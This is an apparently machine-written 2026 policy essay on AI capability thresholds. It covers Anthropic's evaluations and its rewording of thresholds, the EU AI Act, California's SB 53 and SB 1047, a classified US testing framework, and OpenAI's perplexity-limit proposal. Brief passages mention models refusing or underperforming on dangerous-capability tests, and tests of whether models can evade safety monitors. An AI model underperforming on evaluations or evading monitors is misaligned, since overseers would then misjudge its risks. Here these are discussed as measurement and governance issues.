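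Automated tests are faster, but models increasingly score above their cut-offs. On a multiple-choice virology test, Anthropic treats a score of 0.221 as notable because that was the experts' average. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58. On two longer tasks about obtaining and designing a virus, the warning score is 0.80, and the model scored 0.81 and 0.87. Once every new model exceeds the warning score, Anthropic can no longer use the test to judge whether a model is safe enough to release without extra safeguards.

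The score that triggers a warning can also change between models. In one automated test, a model must design DNA fragments that would assemble into a dangerous virus and evade DNA suppliers' screening. In the May system card, a model reached "high concern" if it evaded all screening methods for at least one pathogen. In September, a model had to meet all five of the test's criteria for all ten pathogens, on all methods. Mythos 5.1 met the five criteria for one pathogen, which would have counted as high concern in May only if it evaded every screening method. Anthropic plans to drop the test because it doubts that designs that score well would work biologically.

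Low scores can also mislead if testers do a poor job of elicitation, the researchers' term for drawing out a model's abilities. Models trained to refuse dangerous requests may refuse the test questions too. Anthropic therefore ran many of its biology tests on a version of Mythos 5.1 without that training, but even this version occasionally refused or underperformed.

Test results also depend on how many attempts a model gets. A model that solves a problem on 5% of attempts will probably fail if testers try once, but over 20 independent attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that some of its tests had left out basic techniques such as taking the best of several answers, though it thought the risk of seriously underestimating its models was low.

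*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* raises a similar concern about the RNA task. The model could use one million tokens, which cost about $50, while its human competitors had two to three hours, and their time would cost $150 to $250 an hour. The review estimates that people received two to ten times the model's resources and asks Anthropic to show how the model's scores change with a larger budget.

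### When a company cannot rule a capability out

A model that fails easy questions about viruses almost certainly can't guide a novice through making one, but a model that passes may not be able to either, because making a weapon also takes materials, time and laboratory skill. Anthropic says its models now pass most of the tests it can run quickly, which leaves them in what it calls a "zone of ambiguity". Whether a model in that zone is treated as over the cut-off depends on the company's default for uncertain cases.

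Anthropic first activated its "AI Safety Level 3" protections in May 2025, for Claude Opus 4. They included classifiers against weapons-related requests and stronger security for the model's weights. Anthropic later explained that it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training develop such weapons. At the time, it called the decision "precautionary and provisional" and said it had not determined whether Opus 4 had definitely passed the threshold.

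A commenter on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a critical EA Forum post, quoted that statement and wondered how a model that has reached the level differs from one that a company merely treats as if it had. The safeguards are much the same in both cases, but it is much harder to persuade anyone else when the company is unsure the model has reached the level. Anthropic concedes that, because it was uncertain, it had a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act.

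The safeguards also didn't cover every use when they were activated. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the classifiers did not cover contractors' conversations until April 2026, eleven months after the decision to activate the safeguards.

OpenAI made a comparable decision in August 2026 about its unreleased model Astra. After preliminary tests and expert assessments, it announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, began monitoring the model during training, testing and use, and said government agencies and safety organisations would test it. Unlike Anthropic in 2025, OpenAI applied these safeguards to a model still in development.

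*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* notes that Anthropic introduced the protections for its novel weapons threshold with Claude Mythos 5, even though it concluded that the model fell short of that threshold. The post proposes published warning levels below the threshold, which would let outsiders see why a company had acted. That seems useful because outsiders currently learn that a model is below the threshold and has the threshold's safeguards, but not how close it came.

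For automated AI research, Anthropic acknowledged in February 2026 that ruling out the threshold was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it wanted. It still determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, and argued in a risk report that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. With access to some confidential material, METR (2026) reviewed the argument and found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. By August, Anthropic was less confident about Model 2, an unreleased model. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company's most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models' capabilities.

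### How Anthropic reworded its thresholds

As its models improved, Anthropic also changed the wording of the thresholds it tested them against. It rewrote the novel-weapon threshold on 26 May 2026, two days before releasing Opus 4.8. The earlier wording comes from the February version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

| Part of the threshold | February 2026 | Since 26 May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
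| Who uses the model | For example, a moderately resourced team with expert backing | A well-resourced team without a world-leading specialist |
| What the model does | Significantly helps to make or obtain a weapon and use it | Replaces the specialist, from design to dissemination |
| Harm | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

In the Opus 4.8 system card, Anthropic calls the change a clarification of what it had always meant. It adds that the earlier models it placed below the old threshold would also fall below the new one, for the same reasons. In its policy's own changelog, Anthropic says the update "revises" the threshold to fit the threat better.

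Mowshowitz calls the new threshold "strictly harder" to cross and thinks the change weakens the policy. He argues that a well-funded state might succeed with a group of second-rank virologists, and that a model could be dangerous without helping at every stage. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* also concludes that the revision raises the bar, and expresses some doubt that Anthropic was right to skip new human-run tests for Opus 4.8.

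The critics are probably right about the overall effect, although "strictly" goes too far, because the new wording requires less harm than the old and assumes a richer team, which would need less help. A model that greatly speeds up the work of people who are already weapons experts could have met the February wording, but it would meet the new one only if it could also replace an expert. This is a real possibility, since the Opus 4.8 system card reports uncertainty about how much the model might speed up such experts' work. Mowshowitz does not believe that Opus 4.8 fell between the two thresholds, but he wants Anthropic to say so if a model ever does.

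The AI research threshold has changed more often. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* preserves the 2024 wording.

| Version | When a model crosses the AI research threshold |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | It can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, or dramatically accelerates AI development |
| March 2025 | The same two conditions, now as separate thresholds with their own safeguards |
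| February 2026 | It could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one |
| July 2026 | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation, and looks likely to accelerate further |

Doubling the pace means making two years' normal progress in one. In Anthropic's example, a normal year brings three times as much compute and methods three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain. Two such years bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so the pace has doubled if a single year brings that much. Researchers could become twice as productive without coming close to this, and in April Anthropic clarified that it did not mean productivity.

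The July revision also excludes cases where AI only offsets a slowdown. Suppose that AI progress would have slowed to half its usual pace without AI tools, but the tools bring it back to normal. AI has then doubled the pace relative to what it would have been, but the model does not cross the threshold because overall progress is no faster than before. Anthropic reasons that such a trend might continue unchanged, whereas it wants the threshold to mark the start of runaway self-improvement. It admits that this has been "difficult to operationalize". Mowshowitz (2026) was still disputing the threshold's application in November, accusing Anthropic in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* of "gaslighting" readers about this risk.

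The consequences of crossing a threshold have also changed. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Since February 2026, it has separated its own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. It argues that if one careful company paused, less careful competitors would set the pace of development.

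Anthropic still promises to delay a "highly capable" model as needed in some situations, such as when the company has a clear lead and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. A model is "highly capable" only if it crosses the AI research threshold, so each rewording of that threshold also changes when the promise applies.

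## Can a law use a model's capabilities to decide who is covered?

A law can use capabilities to decide which models it covers, but it needs some other way to decide which models to test. If the law requires testing only for dangerous models, someone must test a model to find out whether the requirement applies. A developer that never runs the tests has no result that would bring its model under the law.

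Testing every model would solve this, but it would be expensive. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models that reached 10^23 FLOP. If five outside experts had to judge whether each model could help with a biological weapon, regulators would need about 1,000 expert assessments, and more whenever developers released new models.

Governments have dealt with the problem in three ways. The EU presumes that a model is highly capable if its training compute is above 10^25 FLOP, and lets the provider argue otherwise. The European Commission can also designate particular models under the AI Act, as can the director of the US National Security Agency (NSA) under a June 2026 executive order. California requires large frontier developers to assess their own models.

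California uses compute and revenue to determine which developers have the duty, and uses self-assessment only after that. Developers therefore can't decide for themselves that the law doesn't apply, as employers could under New York City's hiring law.

### Presumption, rebuttal and designation in the EU

The EU AI Act's stricter category covers models with "high-impact capabilities", defined as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. This threshold is relative to the frontier, so it rises whenever someone releases a better model. Suppose the best models score 150 on some index of capability, and a model with this score can help a novice make a dangerous virus. If the best models score 170 two years later, the older model no longer has high-impact capabilities under the Act's definition, though it can still help make the virus.

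The compute presumption partly makes up for this. If the older model took more than 10^25 FLOP to train, it stays in the category until its provider persuades the Commission to remove it.

Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition or of learning that it will, so a notification may describe a model that doesn't exist yet. The provider can include arguments against the classification, but it must show that the model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If its evidence is too weak, the model stays in the category. Before training, the provider has no test results, so it would have to rely on forecasts or on limits built into the design, such as a model that produces only video.

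Under the Commission's guidelines, these arguments depend on whether the model matches the most advanced ones. On that reading, good safeguards don't help the provider's case, because they don't make the underlying model less capable. Leading companies are unlikely to try a rebuttal, because a company that advertises its model as the best in the world would struggle to argue that it lags behind others.

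Designation adds models that the presumption missed. The Commission can designate a model whose provider should have notified it but didn't, and it can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP. In deciding whether a model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models, it considers the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act:

| Subject | Criteria in Annex XIII |
|---|---|
| Size and training | Number of parameters; quality or size of the training data; training compute, or signs of it such as cost, duration and energy use |
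| What the model can do | Types of input and output; results on benchmarks and other evaluations, including its autonomy, its ability to learn new tasks and the tools it can use |
| Reach | Registered business users in the EU, with high impact presumed from 10,000; number of registered end-users |

The annex doesn't weight its criteria or set a passing score, and the only number in it is 10,000 business users. Most of the criteria describe what went into the model or how many people use it. The Act accepts either equivalent capabilities or equivalent impact, so the Commission could try to designate a very popular model of middling ability.

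DeepSeek's V4-Pro would be a natural candidate for designation if its total compute turned out to be below 10^25 FLOP. The Commission could cite its size and training data, and compare its test results with those of the leading models. A small model with a narrow but dangerous skill would be harder to designate because it would look unremarkable on nearly every criterion.

Officials also need a reason to look at a model whose provider has told them nothing. The Act's scientific panel, a group of independent experts, can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or belongs in the stricter category. The alert must set out facts and reasons. The panel can ask the Commission to request information from the provider, but it needs some grounds for suspicion first. The experts can test an open-weight model themselves. With a closed model,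 they can observe only what the public version does, and they can learn very little about a model that a company uses only internally.

Six months after a designation, a provider with new and detailed reasons can ask the Commission to reconsider, and it can ask again six months after a refusal. One such reason would be that competitors had released much better models, since the definition changes as the most advanced models improve.

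No designation or successful rebuttal appears to have become public by early December 2026. The Commission has had its enforcement powers only since August, and Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that their first test concerned incidents at AI laboratories. The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk while protecting trade secrets. That list would include designated models but not those whose providers had successfully rebutted the classification, so outsiders might never hear about a successful rebuttal.

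### What California's definition of catastrophe does

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk also uses a descriptive cut-off of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The definition determines what covered developers have to look for, disclose and avoid making false statements about, but not which developers the law covers.

Suppose a large frontier developer finds that its new model gives expert-level help with nerve agents, makes biased loan decisions, and helps criminals run scams. Under SB 53, the developer must assess the nerve-agent problem because it could lead to mass deaths. Biased loan decisions are outside the law's definition of catastrophic risk, however many people they affect. The scams are probably outside it too. If 100,000 victims lose $20,000 each, the losses total $2 billion, but they come from many separate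 crimes, and the definition requires a single incident. The definition also covers theft by a model only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight.

The definition excludes information that people could find in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. This sets a baseline, much as OpenAI and Anthropic do when they compare a model's help with that of tools from an earlier year. The baseline can be unclear when a model combines public information. If a model gathers steps from 40 published papers into one working plan, a lawyer could argue that the plan is excluded because every fact in it was already public, or that it isn't because the plan itself was not.

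Deaths and damage would be a poor test of coverage because nobody can count them in advance. A developer might conclude that the worst plausible incident would kill 40 people. If coverage depended on this estimate, the developer would be exempt, and nobody outside the company would see its reasoning. Under SB 53, a large frontier developer that reaches this conclusion must still publish a summary of its assessment.

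California's law defines how much harm counts, but each large developer decides in its own framework how capable a model must be before that harm becomes a concern. Two companies can comply with the same law while setting very different capability thresholds.

### A classified threshold in Washington

The federal government tests models itself, but only for developers that volunteer. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave the Treasury and the departments of War and Homeland Security 60 days to create a classified process for measuring models' "advanced cyber capabilities". They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA consults other officials and then decides whether a model meets that threshold.

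The public text gives no figure for compute, revenue or test scores. It mentions only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would presumably not qualify.

Under the voluntary framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, reports that a May draft had allowed up to 90 days and that some industry officials had pushed for 14. Nothing in this section of the order authorises mandatory licensing or approval before release. Crossing the threshold therefore creates no legal duty, and the framework gives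 the government no way to examine a model if its developer chooses not to take part.

This may not be fully voluntary in practice. The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), calls the order "voluntary in form" but notes that it creates lasting mechanisms, including the classified benchmarks and the review period. In 高 (2026), *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, a report in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, Georgetown University analyst Jessica Ji argues that a company cannot realistically refuse once the White House decides that its model threatens national security.

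Events in June support her. According to 高, an export-control directive from the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 offline. At the government's request, OpenAI then limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to trusted partners, and officials approved access case by case. Both happened before the framework was ready, so they show how much pressure the government can apply without it.

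On 3 August the White House announced that it had finished the framework, but it did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or a starting date, as Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. The next day, officials reviewed it with representatives of more than ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Although the White House had called the framework finished, the participants were still discussing whether they needed another meeting to settle details. The White House had still not published the framework on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

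One part of the definition leaked. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people familiar with the policy who said the review would not apply to open-weight models. The article adds that government advisers told companies this was the position for now. Although the headline refers to "lower-cost" models, the reported exemption depends on whether the developer publishes the weights, so even an expensive open model would be exempt.

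The exemption for open models is hard to reconcile with a threshold based on capability. Dahlkamp and colleagues note that open models don't yet match the top American products. If they are below the threshold, the exemption will have no effect until an open model becomes good enough at hacking to cross it. An early look would be most useful at that point, because nobody can recall an open model after its release. In the exemption's favour, the administration wants to avoid slowing American developers in their competition with China, and a voluntary American review would be unlikely to attract the Chinese companies behind many open models.

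### How much of a threshold can stay secret

There are good reasons to keep some of the framework classified. Public test questions can end up in training data, which raises scores without a matching rise in ability. A developer that knows the cutoff score can aim just below it, as with a published compute threshold. A realistic hacking test may also contain working attacks or reveal which weaknesses the NSA knows about.

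These reasons for secrecy are strongest for the test questions and weaker for the rest. Without revealing any attacks, the government could describe in general terms what a covered model can do, how long the decision takes and how a company can contest it. The order requires classified benchmarking, but it doesn't require officials to hide the surrounding procedure.

More than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House in September to publish the framework. According to Stan (2026), in *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret*, they argued that secrecy entrenches the largest laboratories because officials had generally left smaller and open-source developers out of the preview. Five Democratic senators had already asked for the criteria in August.

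Large companies' advantage could grow over time, even if the White House briefed everyone equally from now on. A laboratory that submits five models and learns that the two best at hacking are covered knows roughly where the threshold lies. A start-up with one model learns only whether that model is covered, possibly just before a launch it has already paid for.

Secrecy also makes errors harder to find. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as those run by MITRE and Carnegie Mellon University, assess the evaluation standards, while government agencies still make the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities, and their contracts restrict outside work, so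 they don't depend on money from AI developers. The extra review would add time and expense, but it would answer the strongest objection, the lack of an outside check, without publishing the tests. It therefore seems a better first step than full disclosure.

### OpenAI's proposal to use perplexity

A hacking test finds only hacking ability. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a more general measure that doesn't require anyone to know in advance which dangerous skill to look for. The measure is perplexity, whose logarithm is the loss used in scaling laws:

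log-perplexity = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) ÷ *n*

Here *n* is the number of tokens in the test text, and each *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If a model gave every correct token a probability of one half, its log-perplexity would be ln 2, or about 0.69.

Cornelißen (2026) reports in *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's own code and GPT-4o about 0.90. Assuming natural logarithms, these scores correspond to typical probabilities of 37% and 41% for the correct token. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70, where the typical probability is about 50%.

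He doesn't know what those capabilities will be and concedes that "we may not be testing for them today" (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). He therefore wants developers to agree on a series of common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and to cross each one only after their ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a specific milestone. His example of a milestone is a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble.

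OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, called more broadly on 30 November for limits on how far AI may surpass people. Developers would need safeguards in place before each increase in capability (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Both proposals concern commitments between companies, but a legislature could in principle use perplexity as a threshold too.

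A legal threshold based on perplexity would reflect some algorithmic progress. It would also be practical, because a developer can measure perplexity during pre-training, long before a finished model is ready for capability tests. At the recent rate of progress, models would reach a perplexity limit quickly. OpenAI's loss would take about 16 months to fall from 0.90 to 0.69 at the rate since February 2026, compared with nine and a half years at the rate between 2022 and early 2026.

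### Anthropic's reply

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, agrees that laboratories should share such data, and he published Anthropic's loss curve in December. He objects to using loss as a limit mainly because it leaves out reinforcement learning, a problem that applies to Anthropic's models as well as OpenAI's. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's capability index.

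Kaplan concludes that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". A model that predicts text very well is probably capable, but one that predicts it less well may be just as capable after enough further training. A safety limit needs the upper bound because it must guarantee that the models it permits are not too capable.

Caputo had already warned of a similar weakness in compute thresholds in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025). Laws on frontier AI assumed that larger pre-training runs would remain the way to build better models, just as companies were turning to reasoning instead. OpenAI's figures fit that warning up to late 2025. Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) that pre-training changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, then improved sharply from GPT-5.3 onwards.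 A perplexity limit would have missed most of OpenAI's progress in the earlier period, but would capture much more of its progress now.

A limit would also change what developers do. They could pre-train smaller models and put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be less safe. They could also use the waiting time to find better training methods, a problem Lorica (2026) raises in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*.

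In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how fast capability would keep rising under a perplexity cap. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability rose 52% as fast as it did at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If closed models behaved the same way, a cap would at most roughly halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that they would, especially once a cap had pushed every company towards methods it didn't restrict. Halving the speed would still be a large effect for a single limit, so the estimate counts against using a perplexity cap to stop progress but not against using one to slow it.

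Perplexity per token is also hard to compare between companies, because each splits text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-word text equally well, and the logarithms in the formula add up to 1,300 for both. If one company splits the text into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,700, their log-perplexities are 1.00 and 0.76, so a limit of 0.80 would stop only the second company.

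Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would fix this. The companies would also have to use the same test text, one that none of them had trained on. Someone independent could keep the text secret, which would be better than keeping the rules secret. Kaplan's complaint that developers can easily make their loss look worse would remain, because a company could still weaken its model's predictions on purpose.

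The dispute is narrower than it first appears, because Pachocki never proposed using perplexity alone and Kaplan doesn't reject common limits. According to Faisal, Kaplan would combine a capability score for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade safety monitors, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. These measures reflect the danger more directly than loss does, but they reintroduce the problems of capability testing, and Anthropic has struggled to measure how much AI is speeding up its own research.

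Kaplan also wants outside auditors to work inside the laboratories and check the measurements on unreleased models. They would be there before anyone knew whether a particular model was dangerous, so a developer could not escape a capability threshold by not testing its models. A law would still need to define which companies must admit the auditors, and it could do so by training compute or spending.

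## How do cost and political pressure shape thresholds?

California's legislature used both compute and spending to set the threshold in *Senate Bill No. 1047*, which it passed in August 2024. The bill defined a "covered model" as one whose training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. Before training, its developer would have needed a way to shut the model down and a written safety protocol. The developer would have been barred from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm, and would have had to hire an independent auditor every year.

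The cost condition spared smaller companies, but it also raised the threshold. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 price of $70 million for 10^26 operations, a training run would have needed about 1.4 × 10^26 to cost $100 million. If the computation a dollar buys kept doubling every two years, developers could have trained larger and larger models without meeting the condition:

| Year | Cost of 10^25 FLOP | Cost of 10^26 FLOP | Compute that $100 million buys |
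|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $7 million | $70 million | 1.4 × 10^26 |
| 2026 | $3.5 million | $35 million | 2.9 × 10^26 |
| 2028 | $1.8 million | $18 million | 5.7 × 10^26 |

The bill adjusted the $100 million cost condition for inflation, which would have raised the last column a little. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the compute figure by regulation, but not the cost condition. Lowering the compute figure to 10^25 would have added hardly any models, because a run that cost $100 million would normally have passed 10^26.

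According to the forum essay *Thoughts on SB 1047*, an early draft of the bill also covered efficient developers by including models trained with less than 10^26 operations if their developers expected them to match the performance of a 2024 model trained with more. This clause might have covered many of the 2026 Claude models that McCandlish placed below 10^26. It would have been hard to apply, though, because in July 2024 no developer had officially reported a model above 10^26 to compare with. The legislature passed the bill without this clause.

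### Newsom's veto

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions if a large system performed them.

SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, kept the compute threshold at 10^26 operations, although a legislature that took the worry about small models seriously would have lowered or replaced it. A specialised model trained with 10^24 operations is therefore outside SB 53, as it would have been outside SB 1047. The new law replaced the training-cost condition with a revenue condition for the heavier duties, and it mainly requires developers to disclose what they do about risk. Newsom seems to have cared more about how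 heavy the duties were than about the criteria for covering a model.

### How the legislature narrowed SB 53

The 8 July 2025 version of SB 53 had no revenue condition. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), the bill applied to anyone who had trained at least one foundation model with more than 10^26 operations. These developers had duties for *all* their foundation models, although their safety protocols could exclude harmless ones if they explained how. At a hearing on 16 July, the bill's author agreed to add a revenue condition of $100 million to protect start-ups. The committee noted that Anthropic had recently proposed the same figure.

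By September the legislature had changed the bill again. For a hearing on the 11th, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed the amendments made "to address opposition concerns". The main ones helped different companies:

| Change | Who benefited |
|---|---|
| Revenue line for the full duties rose from $100 million to $500 million | Frontier developers with revenue between the two figures |
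| Duties now covered only models above 10^26 | The largest developers, for all their smaller models |
| Attorney General lost the power to redefine who is covered | Well-funded developers that a later regulation might have added |
| Independent audits, due from 2030, disappeared | All large developers |
| Fewer incidents counted as reportable | Developers whose models escape, or whose model weights someone steals, without injuring anyone |
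| Maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million | All large developers |
| Contractors lost whistleblower protection | Developers that hire outside testers |

Raising the revenue line probably released very few companies at first. In mid-2025, Epoch AI estimated that only two models, from two different developers, exceeded 10^26. The change matters more to a growing company, which can now earn five times as much before it has to publish a safety framework. Developers with less than $100 million in revenue gained duties, because the July amendments had left them out and the final law requires a short transparency report and incident reports from every frontier developer.

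Limiting the duties to models above 10^26 had a larger effect. A laboratory that had trained one model with 3 × 10^26 operations and five with 5 × 10^25 would have owed six transparency reports under the July text, one for each model at release, but would owe only one under the final law. Anthropic may have been in roughly this position in 2026. The July text was close to what *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) had recommended that month, which was to regulate large developers instead of particular models.

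Removing the Attorney General's power did not immediately free any company from obligations. From 2027, however, the Attorney General could have used that power to cover a well-funded laboratory whose models all stayed below 10^26. The July text did not let the Attorney General cover companies that were poorly funded or well behind the frontier, only send the legislature a proposal about them.

The final law's narrower definition of an incident may have mattered in the Hugging Face case. In July 2025 the bill required developers to report any loss of control of a foundation model that caused "damage to rights in money or property", and it set no compute threshold for the model. Under that wording, OpenAI might have had to report the break-in if it caused Hugging Face a financial loss. Under the final law, a loss of control counts as an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury.

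One change went in the opposite direction, lowering the number of deaths or serious injuries that makes a risk "catastrophic" from more than 100 to more than 50.

*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening of the bill to lobbying by the technology industry. The committee did not record who asked for which amendment, and the industry was divided. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups objected to the revenue condition, even after it had risen to $500 million. They argued that the law should be based on a model's risk instead of its developer's size, and cited DeepSeek. They also called a $1 million fine excessive for what might be a paperwork error, and asked for at least 60 days to correct mistakes. Anthropic supported the bill and welcomed the exemptions for smaller companies.

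The revenue condition was added with the stated aim of protecting start-ups, but most of the later amendments helped companies that did not need protection. Of the seven changes in the table, only raising the revenue threshold was aimed at smaller firms.

### New York adopts California's definitions

The New York legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before California had finished narrowing SB 53. New York later replaced the act's compute-based test for large developers with California's revenue test. This change exempted any company that had trained a very large model with investors' money but had less than $500 million in revenue.

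The maximum penalties also fell by a factor of ten. The original maximums of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones match what SB 1047 would have allowed for a model that cost $100 million to train, because that bill capped penalties at 10% of the cost of compute for a first violation and 30% for later ones. New York's penalties don't grow with the cost of the model, as SB 1047's would have, so they are less of a deterrent for the most expensive models.

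According to the committee's September analysis, the New York bill also included whistleblower protections for employees and contractors. The amended act lacks these protections but keeps the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

Illinois then adopted the same two numbers, so concessions that opponents won in Sacramento in the summer of 2025 determine which companies have the heavier duties in three states.

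### What compliance might cost

Nobody in this debate appears to have published an estimate of what a frontier AI law costs a developer, so the cost used here is an assumption. Suppose a company hires five specialists at $300,000 a year each and spends another $500,000 a year on lawyers and outside testing, or $2 million a year in total. The table compares that cost, and two maximum fines, with the revenue of a small and a large firm. The EU row treats both revenues as euros.

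| Cost or fine | Share of $20 million in revenue | Share of $20 billion in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million a year for compliance | 10% | 0.01% |
| $1 million, SB 53's maximum penalty per violation | 5% | 0.005% |
| Maximum EU fine (3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher) | 75% | 3% |

A fixed cost takes up a thousand times as large a share of the small firm's revenue as of the large firm's. In practice, the large firm would spend more because it has more models to test and more users to monitor. But even if it spent 50 times as much, or $100 million, that would be 0.5% of its revenue, compared with 10% for the small firm.

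SB 53 avoids most of this problem, because a firm this small has only the basic duties and faces no civil penalty. The firm's short transparency report might take an employee a day or two to write. The EU has no similar exemption for small firms.

Comparing compliance costs with revenue also exaggerates the burden on a young AI company, which may have few sales but a lot of investors' money. On the price trend above, a training run of 10^26 operations costs about $35 million in 2026, and a year of compliance at $2 million would add about 6%. For a run of 10^25 operations, which costs about $3.5 million, it would add about 57%. Lowering the threshold without exempting small companies would therefore make compliance a much larger share of the cost of developing a model.

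The extra cost also depends on what a company already does. Anthropic said that SB 53's requirements "would formalize practices" that it and many other frontier companies already followed. The law adds little for these companies beyond legal risk and some paperwork, but a new competitor without a safety team would have to build one.

### The dispute over 10^25

In June 2026 Anthropic proposed a federal law with a lower compute threshold and heavier duties. It would apply to models trained with more than 10^25 operations only if their developer earned more than $500 million a year from AI or spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development. Quartz (2026) reported that these models would need independent safety tests. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, governments could block a release that posed a significant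 risk of catastrophe, and fines would depend on a company's global revenue.

Anthropic previously preferred transparency laws. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that rules drafted in 2023 or 2024 could easily have created pointless compliance work and missed the main risks, because nobody yet knew what form those risks would take. By 2026, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argued that AI was advancing too fast for transparency alone to be enough. IT之家 reported that McCandlish said Anthropic had regarded 10^26 as a starting point when it supported SB 53.

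In October the press obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had given to a few congressional offices. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the bill combined a 10^25 threshold with a $500 million revenue test and would let courts halt a model for 45 days. David Sacks, an investor and President Trump's former AI "czar", responded on X that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and damage start-ups (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026).

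Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November, after Amodei had again called for federal legislation. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, he said that the threshold was about 100 times below the compute of the leading models, roughly 10²⁷ FLOPs, and that large laboratories could absorb the costs more easily than small ones. Axios reported in December that Sacks had called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape regulation to serve their own interests.

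### Is 10^25 a hundred times below the frontier?

Sacks's figure could be right for the largest training runs, whose compute totals are mostly secret. But it doesn't describe the frontier as a whole well, since some of the Claude models that advanced the frontier were trained with less than 10^26. For a model trained with 5 × 10^25, his figure is off by a factor of five.

A ratio of compute is also a poor guide to how capable the smaller model is. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year, a model trained with 10^25 operations in October 2026 can do what would have taken 2.7 × 10^26 in October 2023. That is well above the threshold President Biden chose that month to catch the next generation of models.

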